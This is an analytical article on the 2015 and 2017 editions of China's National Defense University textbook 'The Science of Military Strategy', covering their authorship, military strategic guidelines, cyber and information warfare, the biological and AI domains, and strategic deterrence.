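# The Science of Military Strategy from China's National Defense University: the 2015 and 2017 editions

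## Two institutions and one title: the strategy textbooks before 2015

*The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学, *zhanlüe xue*), or SMS, is the title of a series of textbooks on strategy for senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Two PLA institutions separately write books under this title. The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the PLA's main institute for research on strategy and doctrine, and the National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing trains senior officers. The NDU published a new edition in April 2015 and revised it in May 2017. Neither edition appears to have a full published English translation, so people who don't read Chinese know them through analysts' summaries and through the English version of the NDU's 2020 revision, whose text differs in places.

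The PLA defines the study of strategy broadly, to include the general laws of war, national defense and the building of armed forces, so a single volume can hold chapters on both deterrence and the future of the navy. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, compared the 2017 and 2020 revisions in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* and classed the books as "doctrinal teaching materials". They are not doctrine itself, which gives binding instructions on how to fight. The NDU has used earlier editions to teach commanders at the level of senior colonel (one step below major general) and above. Luo Jinmu (2026), in *国防大学：帮“关键少数”上好“关键一课”*, a report in the PLA's newspaper on anti-corruption teaching at the NDU, similarly quoted a university leader who called the senior students important commanders on the future battlefield.

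### The two lines of editions

| Year | Institution | Editor | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | AMS | Gao Rui | |
| 1999 | NDU | Wang Wenrong | |
| 2001 | AMS | Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi | English version from the AMS's own press, 2005 |
| 2013 | AMS | Shou Xiaosong | English translation by CASI |
| 2015 (April) | NDU | Xiao Tianliang | |
| 2017 (May) | NDU | Xiao Tianliang | Revision of the 2015 edition |
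| 2020 (August) | NDU | Xiao Tianliang | Second revision; English translation by CASI |

The two translations by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) carry the same English title, although the original books come from different institutions. This may help explain why the 2020 book is often wrongly credited to the AMS, as the successor to the 2001 and 2013 volumes. It is an NDU book. In his China Brief article, Wuthnow identifies the team that coordinated it as NDU staff under Xiao Tianliang, then the university's deputy commandant, and the same team had coordinated the 2015 edition and the 2017 update. The contents also support this attribution. The 2017 revision has 24 chapters and 442 pages, while the 2020 revision has 25 chapters and 452 pages, and the one additional chapter deals with joint logistics.

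A reader who compares the 2013 and 2020 books, believing both are the AMS's, will mistake differences between two groups of authors for a change in Chinese thinking over seven years. It is sounder to compare editions from the same institution, which means 2001 with 2013 for the AMS, and 2015, 2017 and 2020 for the NDU. It is unclear whether the AMS will publish further editions. PLA contacts have suggested to foreign analysts that the two institutions may now divide the work, with the NDU writing about strategy and the AMS about the lower levels of war.

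### The military strategic guidelines

Neither institution decides China's military strategy. The Central Military Commission does that. It is the Party body, with Xi Jinping as its chairman, that commands the PLA, and it sets the strategy in what the PLA calls the military strategic guidelines, which it does not publish in full. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained in China Brief's *China’s New Military Strategy*, an article of July 2015, what a guideline contains:

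1. The strategic opponent. The threat this opponent poses determines the "operational target", the forces the PLA must be able to fight.
2. The main strategic direction, meaning the geographic focus of a likely conflict. Resources go there first.
3. The basis of preparations for military struggle. This is a statement of the kind of war the PLA has to be ready for, and it usually follows from a judgement about how armed forces now fight.
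4. The basic guiding thought, a few general principles for campaigns and operations.

The Commission changes the guideline when it concludes that one or more of these components have changed. Fravel counts eight guidelines between 1949 and the change that became public in 2015, of which only those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 were major departures. The Gulf War prompted the 1993 guideline. Jiang Zemin, then the Commission's chairman, told the PLA to prepare for local (geographically limited) wars under "modern especially high-technology conditions". In June 2004 he replaced that phrase with "under the conditions of informationization". Informationization is the PLA's word for the spread of information systems and networks through weapons, sensors and command.

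Active defense, the PLA's founding strategic idea, underlies these adjustments. It is defensive in strategy but allows offensive action in operations and tactics. A commander who regards a war as defensive may therefore still attack, and attack early, so the term is a poor guide to how a campaign would look to the opponent.

Outsiders usually learn of a new guideline late because it is normally announced in a speech to an enlarged meeting of the Commission, which the PLA rarely publicizes. Jiang's January 1993 speech was not openly published until 2006. The first public reference to the result of the June 2004 meeting came six months later, in a defense white paper.

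The textbooks are of interest largely because the guidelines are secret. Wuthnow infers that the authors probably had access to non-public material, including the guidelines, and based some of their judgements on it, though the books do not simply reproduce the guidelines. By his account in China Brief, the NDU's 2017 SMS has a chapter on strategic decisions with six criteria for formulating a guideline. The 2020 revision adds a seventh, the "strategic layout" of forces and resources between the main direction and the others. The discussion is abstract and does not refer specifically to the PLA. Students can learn from it how to draw up a guideline, and foreign readers can learn which considerations the teachers of strategy think important, but not which opponent the Commission has chosen.

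The textbooks have also shaped how outsiders read official statements. In China Brief, Fravel relied on the NDU's 1999 SMS to describe the four components, and he pointed to the AMS's 1987 and 2001 books for other authoritative descriptions of the concept. Analysts who look for a new "basis of preparations" in a Chinese white paper are using categories that come in part from these textbooks for officers.

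### The AMS books of 2001 and 2013

The AMS's 2001 SMS is the broadest of the earlier books. Its editors tried to cover as many dimensions of warfare as possible and arranged much of the material by type of activity. It has chapters on strategic decision-making, war preparations, war control and strategic deterrence, then on the principles of strategic action, and then on offense, defense, maneuver, air raids and the defense against them, information operations and support. It does not treat space or cyber strategy as separate subjects.

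Thirty-five scholars under Major General Shou Xiaosong wrote the AMS's 2013 SMS. The 2001 book is about 40 percent longer and is organized differently. The 2013 SMS starts with China's strategic environment and the PLA's "historic mission", then covers the wars the PLA may face, the guidance of local wars, deterrence, operations other than war, and the development of the forces. It discusses nuclear weapons, space and cyberspace as fields of military struggle. The possible conflicts include a large-scale war, fights over disputed territory, and trouble spreading from unstable neighbors. The book also lists patrolling sea lanes among the PLA's tasks. The scholars define military strategy more broadly than their predecessors did and question the traditional dominance of the ground forces.

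Fravel (2016), in *China's Changing Approach to Military Strategy*, compared the two AMS books and concluded that the 2013 edition was an evolution rather than a revolutionary new approach. It adjusted traditional concepts, above all active defense, to new circumstances, and expected the PLA to operate over a larger area. Fravel traced this larger battle space to three causes: China's expanding interests overseas, advances in military technology around the world, and the posture of potential adversaries. The 2013 edition argues that the larger battle space creates a need for greater strategic depth, and it bases much of this argument on "forward defense" and "strategic space", two notions that the 2001 book had barely touched. The reasoning is still defensive in form, but the defense now begins farther from China's borders and coasts.

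Fravel's reading helps readers avoid treating each new term in a later edition as a new strategy. But an old concept can permit quite different behavior once it applies to a larger area, so "evolution" describes the book's reasoning better than it describes the consequences for China's neighbors.

Readers can also use the two AMS books to check claims that the NDU's textbook contains new ideas. The NDU's 2017 SMS has chapters on war control, deterrence and operations other than war, but the AMS had written on all three by 2013, so a chapter title alone is weak evidence that the NDU had a new idea.

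### The guideline change made public in May 2015

A month after the NDU's 2015 SMS came out, the Chinese government published a defense white paper, *China's Military Strategy*, which revealed a ninth guideline. The new guideline dropped only the four characters for "under the conditions of", changing the goal from winning "local wars under the conditions of informationization" (信息化条件下的局部战争) to winning "informationized local wars" (信息化局部战争).

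An AMS researcher quoted in Fravel's China Brief article saw the deletion as "a qualitative change", and a similar comment by an AMS researcher gives the reason. Information had been an important condition of a war that might otherwise resemble earlier ones, but under the new wording it plays the dominant role and changes how a side wins. The principles for operations appear to have changed accordingly. The 2004 version referred to integrated operations and precision strikes to subdue the enemy, while the white paper puts "information dominance" first, followed by precision strikes on strategic points and victory through joint operations. The government also described space and cyberspace as "commanding heights of strategic competition".

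A second judgement concerned the sea. The white paper stressed maritime struggle because of disputes over islands and jurisdiction near China and the growth of Chinese interests far from it. No earlier guideline had singled out one domain for emphasis, though they usually implied that land came first. The navy would gradually shift from defending only the near seas to combining that defense with protection farther out. This resembles the concern with a wider battle space that Fravel found in the AMS's 2013 SMS. He judged the guideline change, too, to be an evolution of the existing strategy.

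The white paper did not state the main strategic direction. Based on an article by Wang Hongguang, a retired lieutenant general, Fravel thought it was still Taiwan, now probably extended to the Western Pacific. It remained unclear whether the direction included the South China Sea.

The government also did not say when the Commission had made its decision. Fravel searched the PLA's newspaper for the new phrase and found 50 uses, 38 of them since the middle of August 2014. Over the same recent period, the old phrase appeared only 13 times, and never in connection with an official announcement or decision by the Commission. He concluded that the change probably dated from the summer of 2014, or perhaps September. Word counts are indirect evidence, but official formulas matter in the PLA's newspaper, and the shift is sharp.

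If Fravel's date is right, the NDU's 2015 SMS was the first edition from either institution to appear under the new guideline, and it appeared unusually soon. The NDU's 1999 edition had come six years after the 1993 guideline, and the AMS's 2001 edition eight years after it. The AMS's 2013 edition came nine years after the 2004 adjustment and just before the next one. The 2017 revision seems to have appeared under the same guideline as the 2015 edition, because the next sign of a new guideline is in the postscript to the 2020 revision. Wuthnow, writing in China Brief, thinks this refers to a decision made after the Party congress of October 2017. As far as the public record shows, the NDU's changes between 2015 and 2017 were not due to a new guideline. Some came from Xi's reorganization of the PLA, which Wuthnow found had influenced the 2017 text.

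### Xiao Tianliang

Xiao led the drafting team for all three of the NDU's recent versions. Its other members were Major General Lou Yaoliang and two professors of strategy, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team coordinated the results. Wuthnow thinks this makes the 2020 book coherent. Although Xiao's name is on the cover, someone else may have written any given passage.

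He is nonetheless a strategist by profession. Born in 1962, Xiao joined the PLA in 1979 and took a doctorate at the NDU in 2000. The *CV of Xiao Tianliang*, posted by Malaysia's National Defence University (UPNM) in July 2023, gives his rank as lieutenant general and his post as president of the NDU. He had earlier headed the NDU's strategy department and served as acting deputy chief of staff in the South China Sea Fleet. His books include one on war control, meaning the effort to keep a war's scale, intensity and duration within limits that serve its political purpose, and another on the use of military forces outside war. Both subjects have chapters in the NDU's 2017 SMS. The CV also links him to study sessions of the Party's Politburo in August 2014 and July 2021, and lists two first prizes, one a PLA teaching award and the other a national textbook award, for "Strategy Science", which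 is probably the SMS under another English name.

Xiao became a full general in March 2024, but his present position is uncertain. In January 2026 David Tsai, a commentator who broke the news of investigations into two members of the Central Military Commission, also claimed that Xi had purged Xiao and Zhong Shaojun, a former aide to Xi who was the NDU's political commissar until October 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) reported the claim and noted that Tsai had been right about earlier arrests but that the Party had announced nothing about either man.

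Part of the claim has since gained support. Caixin's *广东省军区原司令员等四名少将辞去全国人大代表* (2026), a November report on four major generals who resigned from the national legislature, links to an August headline about Zhong and three other senior officers losing their seats. By Caixin's count, 50 deputies from the PLA and the People's Armed Police had resigned or lost their seats since 2023. Zhong's removal makes Tsai's account of Xiao somewhat more credible but does not confirm it, and the Party has made no known announcement that Xiao has left the NDU.

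## The 2015 edition: informationized war and cyberspace

The NDU credits each chapter of its 2015 SMS to named authors, whereas the AMS released its 2013 book in the name of a committee under one of its research departments. In *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy*, Elsa Kania (2015) noted this difference while comparing how the two books treat conflict in cyberspace.

How each book was written affects how much a reader can infer from a single striking sentence. Joe McReynolds, in China Brief's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* (2015), described the AMS's book as a "heavily vetted consensus document" that dozens of senior authors produced over several years. An NDU chapter is the work of a few specialists at most, so a new phrase in it could be one person's favorite idea that Xiao's drafting team left in. But because the specialists are named, an analyst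 can look up what they have written elsewhere.

Wuthnow's chapter list in China Brief is for the 2017 and 2020 revisions. Part one of the 2017 revision has six chapters on the theory of strategy, from judging a situation through decision, planning and implementation to evaluation. Part two has nine chapters on the use of force, starting with crises and deterrence, then the planning, conduct and control of war, and finally operations other than war and operations overseas. Part three has nine chapters on building the army, navy, air force, rocket force, space and cyber forces, People's Armed Police and reserves.

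The 2015 edition probably had much the same structure as the 2017 book, because the NDU issued the latter as a revision (修订) rather than a new edition. At least one heading must have changed, since the PLA's missile force, the Second Artillery, was not renamed the Rocket Force until 31 December 2015. Kania's account confirms that the 2015 edition already had a full chapter on building cyber forces. Other sections covered "military struggle in cyberspace" and operations in "network-electromagnetic space", so the book discussed cyberspace both as a place to fight and as a reason to build new forces.

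### Cyberspace in the AMS's 2013 book and the NDU's 2015 book

The Chinese word translated as "cyber" in these books is *wangluo* (网络), literally "network." The AMS text often uses the term "network domain" (网络领域), while the NDU text uses "network space," or cyberspace (网络空间). Kania wondered whether the AMS sees cyberspace as a separate domain of war while the NDU sees it mainly as a support for conventional fighting, but she allowed that they may just use different words for the same thing. The second explanation seems better, because the NDU would be unlikely to give cyberspace its own chapter on force-building if it saw it chiefly as a support for other forces.

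Kania compared one institution's 2013 book with another's 2015 book, so differences between them could come from the two-year gap or from the different groups of writers. She called the comparison preliminary and left both explanations open. Other evidence helps decide between them for some of the differences.

The AMS text treats reconnaissance, the penetration and monitoring of an opponent's networks, as typically a preparation for later attack. Breaking into a system takes essentially the same methods whether the intruder wants to read it or disrupt it, so at the right moment "one need only press a button" to go from one to the other. The text also considers reconnaissance by itself unlikely to start a war, since all states engage in it. McReynolds's article in China Brief likens the resulting approach to China's "salami slicing" in the South China Sea, where it takes many small peacetime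 steps, none of them likely to cause a war, that leave it better placed if a war comes.

By Kania's account, the 2015 edition does not mention the link between reconnaissance and attack. It calls espionage the most apparent form of peacetime military struggle in cyberspace, citing Prism, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency, and it adds the category of counter-reconnaissance. Kania suggested that Edward Snowden's disclosures may lie behind this. The dates fit, because Snowden revealed Prism in June 2013 and the AMS's book, which took years to write, came out the same year, probably too soon to take account of the news. But an intruder who could copy files could often still damage the system, so the omission is poor evidence that the PLA had stopped regarding reconnaissance as preparation for attack.

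On cyber deterrence the NDU authors are the more confident of the two groups. The AMS authors had reported "very large differences" of opinion on the subject and thought that both its theory and its practice needed improvement. The NDU authors put deterrence first in their list of the forms of cyber conflict, where the AMS had put it last, and split it into two levels:

- Strategic-level cyber deterrence (战略级网络威慑) is a demonstration of the ability to attack on a scale that would do massive damage to an enemy's political, military and economic targets, including its systems for command, communications and intelligence.
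- Tactical-level cyber deterrence (战术级网络威慑) consists mainly of small cyber attacks that help to keep the country secure in peacetime.

Kania found the tactical level unusual for a publication of this kind. She read it as a possible sign that the PLA wanted to deter minor intrusions as well as major attacks, and left open whether it would work in practice. The idea has some logic, because a threat of massive damage is hard to believe when the offense is stealing files. But at the tactical level the deterrent is an actual attack, so it works only if the victim understands who struck and why, and does not strike back harder.

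According to McReynolds, the earlier AMS edition held that a state can attack foreign civilian infrastructure through networks with less risk of escalation than with conventional weapons. The NDU's tactical deterrence seems to depend on a similar assumption. If the assumption is wrong, these small attacks could start the conflict they are meant to prevent.

Both books also give strategic guidance for cyber conflict, and both put defense first. In the AMS book, the fundamental objective is protecting the nation's important information and networks. The book accepts that some attackers will get in and aims to limit the damage to a level China could endure. It describes China as being at a disadvantage against its "primary strategic adversary", implicitly the United States, and therefore advises giving priority to defense without neglecting attack.

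The NDU first tells officers to "defend cyber borders; guard cyber sovereignty and national security". Cyber sovereignty (网络主权) is the idea that a state has the same authority over networks in its territory as over the territory itself. China's civilian leaders had been promoting it, and PLA theorists such as Major General Ye Zheng had written about cyber borders (网络边疆). As far as Kania knew, neither term had appeared before in a military text of this standing. The NDU authors try to reconcile the two by saying that cyberspace "lacks borders, but has sovereignty", but this leaves it unclear where the borders officers are supposed to defend would be.

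The 2015 edition makes a political argument for cyber sovereignty. It starts from the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, and warns that an enemy could use the network to engineer chaos in Chinese society. On this view, defending cyber borders includes protecting political stability, and therefore the Party's rule, as well as military computers. The edition's later date is a good explanation for this emphasis, because civilian leaders were giving cyber sovereignty more and more prominence in these years. But McReynolds reports that the earlier AMS edition already objected to a Western "network hegemony", meaning American and allied control over most of the Internet's core architecture.

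The second piece of guidance applies active defense to cyberspace. The 2015 edition notes that several states, including the United States, have offensive cyber strategies, and it calls for "integrated deterrence and warfare", with cyber attack as a means to victory once a war has begun. Kania thought the connection with active defense was clearer here than in earlier publications, and she inferred that the PLA might justify an offensive cyber campaign as defensive at the strategic level.

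The AMS's 2001 SMS was blunter about information operations, urging the PLA to "gain the initiative through striking first" and to practice "active offense". By 2013 the emphasis had moved to defense, but Kania did not think this ruled out preemption in an informationized war. The NDU's 2015 SMS still states that "victory in war first starts from victory in cyberspace", and a commander who believes this has a strong reason to act early. Between 2001 and 2015, the justification for attacking changed more than the incentive.

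### The call for a unified cyber command

The AMS text had divided China's cyber forces into three types: the PLA's own specialized units; teams in civilian bodies, such as the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, that the PLA has authorized to carry out network warfare; and people outside government whom the state could mobilize. McReynolds read this as the first explicit Chinese acknowledgement that the country had network attack forces. She thought that by claiming to "authorize" the civilian teams, the PLA might be asserting authority over them in a struggle with the ministries. Kania, more cautiously, thought the passage might describe what the PLA intended to build, with its command over the civilian teams still in dispute.

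In either case, many organizations were involved in cyber operations, and the 2015 edition proposed an "authoritative, unified leadership and command organization" to bring them together. Kania compared the proposal to US Cyber Command. She also cited an October 2015 Bloomberg report that China would merge its scattered cyber units into a command directly under the Central Military Commission, and she thought an official announcement might follow as the PLA's reforms continued.

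On 31 December 2015, ten days after her article, Xi presided over a ceremony in Beijing that founded an army headquarters, the Rocket Force and the Strategic Support Force. Ying Shaoji (應紹基), a reserve colonel in Taiwan's air force, expected the Strategic Support Force to consist mainly of cyber, space and electronic warfare units, and attributed its creation to a change in how the great powers fight. Its first commander, Gao Jin, had headed the AMS.

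The book's proposal partly came true eight months after publication. The PLA put its cyber forces under a single new headquarters, but gave it a much wider job than the book had described for a cyber command, and the civilian ministries kept their own teams. The chapter is better evidence that its authors knew where the reform was going than that they influenced it. In its white paper of May 2015, the government had already promised to speed up the development of a cyber force, and staff at a university that trains senior officers would probably have heard about the plans.

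The NDU did not reorganize its textbook to match the Strategic Support Force. The 2017 revision, published more than a year after the force was created, still has separate chapters on space forces and cyber forces. The PLA later adopted a similar division. In April 2024 it dissolved the Strategic Support Force and left a Cyberspace Force, an Aerospace Force and a new Information Support Force directly under the Commission. A separate cyber force is closer to what the 2015 edition had called for nine years earlier.

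### Public opinion, psychological and legal warfare

The 2015 *Science of Military Strategy* also treats information as a weapon against an opponent's will and reputation. The PLA calls the methods for this the "three warfares" (三战): public opinion, psychological and legal warfare. It classes them as wartime political work. The Central Military Commission approved guidelines for the three warfares in 2005 but has not published them, so outsiders again have to use the textbooks as a substitute.

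Kania compared three of these substitutes in *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* (China Brief, 2016). The AMS's 2013 SMS is the least specific. It does not define the three methods, but it recommends using them together to win "discursive power" (话语权), the ability to control how people describe a situation, and mentions propaganda as a way to hide an operation's true aim. The NDU's 2015 edition gives definitions and practical principles on pages 216–218, which the table below summarizes from Kania's account.

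| Method | Aim | Usual level | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion warfare | Weaken the adversary's will to fight through the media; keep soldiers and civilians united at home | Strategic | Demoralize the opponent by a show of strength; build momentum to control the situation; attack key points; avoid harm to one's own side |
| Psychological warfare | Undermine the adversary's combat power, resolve and decisions; split it into factions | Campaign and tactical | Combine with armed attack; attack and defend at the same time, with attack as the priority; use many kinds of forces |
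| Legal warfare | Win "legal principle superiority" and make the adversary's actions look illegitimate | Strategic | National interests are the highest standard; respect the basic principles of law; center on military operations; master the rules and use them flexibly |

In public opinion warfare, speed matters most, because the side that first releases information in a crisis can shape what people think of everything that follows. The 2015 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for the PLA to be first. It also tells officers to exploit the adversary's shortcomings and respond to its media campaigns. Psychological warfare is meant to support combat more directly, by making conventional attacks more effective. Members of the armed forces, reservists and civilians may all wage it.

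The principles of legal warfare require an officer to respect the law and also to treat the national interest as the highest standard. These will sometimes conflict, and the wording suggests that the national interest should then come first. The law includes domestic law, international law and the laws of war, and its main use is to support military operations. These priorities differ from those of a legal adviser whose job is to tell a commander what the law forbids.

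This part of the NDU's book still recommends "striking first" to seize the initiative in psychological warfare, advice that was prominent in the AMS's 2001 discussion of information operations. The defensive tone of the guidance on cyberspace therefore does not indicate a defensive attitude to information in general. An earlier NDU textbook, *An Introduction to Public Opinion Warfare, Psychological Warfare, and Legal Warfare*, supports this reading. The university published it in 2014 after several years' work, and it also emphasizes offense and calls for preparation in peacetime. Much of what looks new compared with the AMS's 2013 book may thus be established NDU teaching.

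Kania linked the principles to events such as China's campaign against the July 2016 ruling in the South China Sea arbitration. Official media called the case a "farce", and diplomats presented China as the defender of international law. The campaign clearly resembles the principles, but a government could run one like it without following a textbook. Kania herself cautioned that these works are mainly theoretical and represent influential institutions, not the PLA as a whole.

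The NDU's 2020 revision added a section on wartime political work to its chapter on war planning, according to Wuthnow's comparison in China Brief. The revision proposes combining political work with information and network operations and making more active use of WeChat and Weibo, two Chinese social media platforms. It treats defense as equally important, on the view that enemies are putting more effort into psychological warfare and persuading people to defect.

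### Integrated joint operations and the gap in capabilities

All this should prepare officers for informationized local war, the kind of war set out in the guideline made public in May 2015. The 2015 and 2017 editions identify its "basic operational form", the PLA's phrase for the dominant way armed forces fight, as integrated joint operations (一体化联合作战). In these operations, the services fight as one networked system. One service's sensor can find a target for another's missile, and a joint command directs both. The 2020 revision replaces the term with "multi-domain integrated joint operations".

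A force of this kind depends on its connections, which is why the 2015 edition gives cyberspace such weight. In Kania's account of the text, superiority in cyberspace and information comes first and is the foundation for superiority across the battlefield. A side that loses its network may still have its ships and aircraft, but their crews can no longer share what they see or act on a common plan.

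The same dependence makes the PLA vulnerable. As McReynolds explained in China Brief, the 2013 AMS edition of The Science of Military Strategy assumed that stronger opponents would get through China's defenses and at times shut down its military networks, and that commanders could not fully rely on their modern command and surveillance systems. American forces in East Asia operate far from home and rely heavily on satellites, while the PLA would be fighting close to its own territory. McReynolds concluded that the PLA might therefore suffer less if both sides lost their networks, which gives it an incentive to attack satellites early.

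The 2017 revision also admits a gap in weapons and networks (pp. 184–187) and calls for asymmetric methods, which means attacking a stronger opponent's weak points instead of trying to match its strengths. The passage may go back to the 2015 edition, but the page numbers and wording are from 2017. It qualifies the confident statements about winning in cyberspace by teaching officers that they might have to fight without the information superiority said to decide modern wars.

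The 2020 revision drops the admission. At about the same place, on page 185, a new section on the characteristics of informationized local wars describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization", meaning the spread of artificial intelligence and related technologies through armed forces.

Part of the explanation may be that the PLA thought it had caught up, as three years of new equipment and reorganization could have made the old assessment of its inferiority look out of date. The drafting team may also have found it awkward to tell senior officers about that inferiority in a book that foreigners read, although this had not stopped it in 2017. Or the team may have cut the assessment to save space, since the 2020 edition added a chapter and several sections but grew by only ten pages.

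## The 2017 revision: deterrence, biology and artificial intelligence

In May 2017 the NDU added biology and intelligent technology to the textbook's chapter on "Military Struggle in New Domains" (新型领域军事斗争). Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, who wrote a study note on the 2020 revision for CASI, date these two subjects to 2017 and the chapter's discussion of space, cyberspace, the deep sea and the polar regions to 2015. They did not compare the two editions line by line, so it is unclear how much else changed.

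The older subjects are mostly places that no single state fully controls. China's National Security Law of July 2015 covers three of them (outer space, the international seabed and the polar regions) in one article. The drafting team added biology and artificial intelligence, which are not places, and so stretched "domain" to mean any field in which states compete for military advantage. A section on the biological domain therefore does not imply that the PLA plans operations there in the way its navy plans operations at sea. The chapter list in China Brief supports this reading, since neither the 2017 nor the 2020 revision gives biology or intelligent technology a force-building chapter like those for space and cyberspace.

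### Biology and the "genetic attack" passage

Senior PLA figures were already writing about biology. In October 2015, the PLA's newspaper described biotechnology as possible "new strategic commanding heights" in a future revolution in military affairs, according to *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (Kania and VornDick, 2019). Five months earlier, the government had used almost the same phrase for space and cyberspace. Kania and VornDick also note that military-civil fusion, the national policy of linking civilian and defense research, gives priority to biology. Zhang Shibo, a retired general and former president of the NDU, counted biology among seven new domains of warfare in his own 2017 book.

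The NDU's section is known abroad mainly for the phrase "specific ethnic genetic attacks" (特定种族基因攻击), which Zhang also used. The phrase refers to hypothetical attacks on people of a particular ancestry. Kania and VornDick reported in a 2019 Defense One article that the section mentions such attacks among the possible new kinds of biological warfare, and National Review later quoted that part of their article.

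Foreign commentators have disagreed about whether the passage describes something its authors feared or something they wanted. National Review treated it as an example of China being "open about its intentions". A 2020 commentary in The Washington Times went further, saying that with this textbook "theory was made into doctrine" and that China was evidently eager to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. But its description of the section repeats Kania and VornDick's sentence almost word for word, so it adds no independent evidence about the Chinese text. It also wrongly calls the convention, a separate 1972 treaty, part of the Geneva Conventions. The convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not ban discussing them in a textbook.

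Kania and VornDick were more careful, writing that the textbook "is considered to be relatively authoritative" and that the section mentions a potential development in warfare. As they report it, the passage does not specify who would carry out such an attack. Wuthnow's point that these books are teaching materials, not doctrine, also applies here.

Fear that foreigners will collect Chinese DNA is a plausible motive for teaching the subject. China has restricted the export of human genetic samples since 1998 and tightened the rules in 2019, partly on security grounds. But "commanding heights" are something an army wants to occupy. Zhang also thought modern biotechnology was showing strong signs of "an offensive capability", though that judgement did not amount to a proposal to use it. The US State Department has separately raised concerns about research at Chinese military medical institutes.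 The textbook has no evidence about those institutes, so it cannot be used to assess the concerns.

The phrase shows at most that the NDU's authors thought senior officers should know of the possibility. Other PLA writing on biology covers much more than weapons. According to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, Chinese strategists tend to study biological warfare together with artificial intelligence and biomechanics, as ways to weaken enemy soldiers or improve their own. This may explain why the NDU added biology and intelligent technology in the same revision.

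### The warning about "technology traps"

Artificial intelligence was not a new subject for the PLA in 2017 either. The white paper of May 2015 had already observed that weapons were becoming 智能化, which its official English version translates as "smart" and analysts now usually render as "intelligentized". The 2017 *Science of Military Strategy* is cautious about the subject, and its section on the intelligent domain warns against "technology traps" that strong powers hype (p. 177).

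The worry is that a rich country can talk up an expensive technology and lead a poorer rival to waste money on it. The usual example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defense in space, which some writers credit with pushing the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. The 2017 edition probably alludes to the Third Offset Strategy, which the US Defense Department announced in 2014 to regain its military lead, in large part through artificial intelligence and autonomy. China could lose by ignoring such a program or by copying it too eagerly.

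The NDU dropped the warning in 2020, after China's leaders had made artificial intelligence a priority. Two months after the 2017 revision came out, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in the field by 2030. That October, Xi told the Party congress to speed up military intelligentization. A textbook that still called the technology a possible foreign trap would have appeared to contradict him. The authors may also have changed their minds because the technology had improved a good deal since 2017.

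Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a "decisive doctrinal turn" in the 2020 revision. The 2017 text shows the doctrine before that revision. It gave intelligent technology its own section, but Wuthnow found that the passage on equipment in the navy chapter still dealt with mechanized and informationized systems.

### What the NDU means by strategic deterrence

Chapter 8 of both revisions is about strategic deterrence. The best substitute in English for the 2017 chapter is its successor, the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, has put online in Chinese and English. Its references to the "new era" and to intelligentized war are probably later additions, but other parts are old. The chapter gives deterrence two functions,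 to stop an opponent from doing something and to force one to do something, and the AMS's 2001 SMS has almost the same sentence.

In the Chinese text, strategic deterrence is a form of military struggle. A state and its armed forces, relying on strong military power, combine many means and skillfully display their strength and their resolve to use it. The opponent then expects to lose more than it could gain, perhaps more than it could bear, and has to back down, compromise or submit. This definition includes both discouraging an opponent from acting, which American strategists would usually call deterrence, and forcing it to change course, which they would call compellence. When a PLA writer calls an operation deterrence, the operation may be meant to change the existing situation as well as preserve it.

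Deterrence needs strength, resolve and a message that the opponent understands. It also needs two sides that reason in similar ways, because threats have little effect on leaders who will fight whatever the consequences. *The Science of Military Strategy* therefore advises officers to study the psychology of the opponent's decision-makers. The best time to act is while those decision-makers are still weighing their options.

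CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study by an American research organization, notes that strategic deterrence historically usually meant nuclear deterrence. The NDU chapter lists five types for China:

- Nuclear deterrence has the greatest shock effect, but the weapons are so destructive that they are hard to use, and a threat against another nuclear power is less credible because that power can retaliate.
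- Conventional deterrence is easier to control and so more believable. Precise modern weapons have also narrowed the gap in effectiveness.
- Space deterrence relies on the ability to jam, damage or destroy space systems. It works only if the technology is real, and law and international opinion constrain it.
- Information deterrence threatens the networks behind electricity, finance, transport and the armed forces. Its source can be hard to identify and its effects can spread beyond the intended target.
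- People's war deterrence is the threat that an invader would face a whole population mobilized to resist. The authors name this and nuclear deterrence as China's basic means.

They then describe eight methods for making a threat felt.

| Method | Examples in the 2020 chapter |
|---|---|
| Create an atmosphere of war | Leaders declare their resolve; the legislature orders mobilization; civilians leave front-line areas |
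| Display advanced weapons | Parades, weapons tests, live firing, visits by warships |
| Hold exercises | Large strategic exercises, joint exercises with other countries |
| Adjust deployments | Mass forces in one direction; move nuclear weapons on land, at sea or in the air |
| Raise combat readiness | Announce a higher alert level; step up reconnaissance and patrols |
| Carry out information attacks | Jam satellites and early-warning aircraft; replace television programs; attack networks |
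| Restrict the opponent's movement | Close off sea areas and airspace in the name of exercises; patrol near the opponent's sea and air routes |
| Launch a warning strike | Hit a few isolated military or political targets with missiles or aircraft |

The last three methods go beyond showing force. An officer following this list could jam a satellite, close a stretch of sea or fire missiles at a target and still classify the action as deterrence. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, the PLA announced exercise zones around the island and fired missiles into them. This is close to the seventh method, though commanders could easily have thought of it without the textbook.

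### The risk of escalation

The authors tell officers to limit a warning strike strictly, so that it does not grow into a war, and to leave room for maneuver. Their advice on communication is harder to follow. One principle calls for a clear message that states the bottom line and what the opponent would gain by changing course. Yet in the passage on exercises, they recommend leaving the opponent unsure whether the troops are training or about to attack. Such uncertainty can deter an opponent, but it can also lead the opponent to strike first.

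The last principle makes this problem worse. Under it, officers should combine deterrence with preparation for combat and be ready to switch to fighting at any time if deterrence fails. This makes sense for the deterring side, because an empty threat does little to deter. But the other side sees forces moving into position for war and cannot reliably tell that they are meant as a warning.

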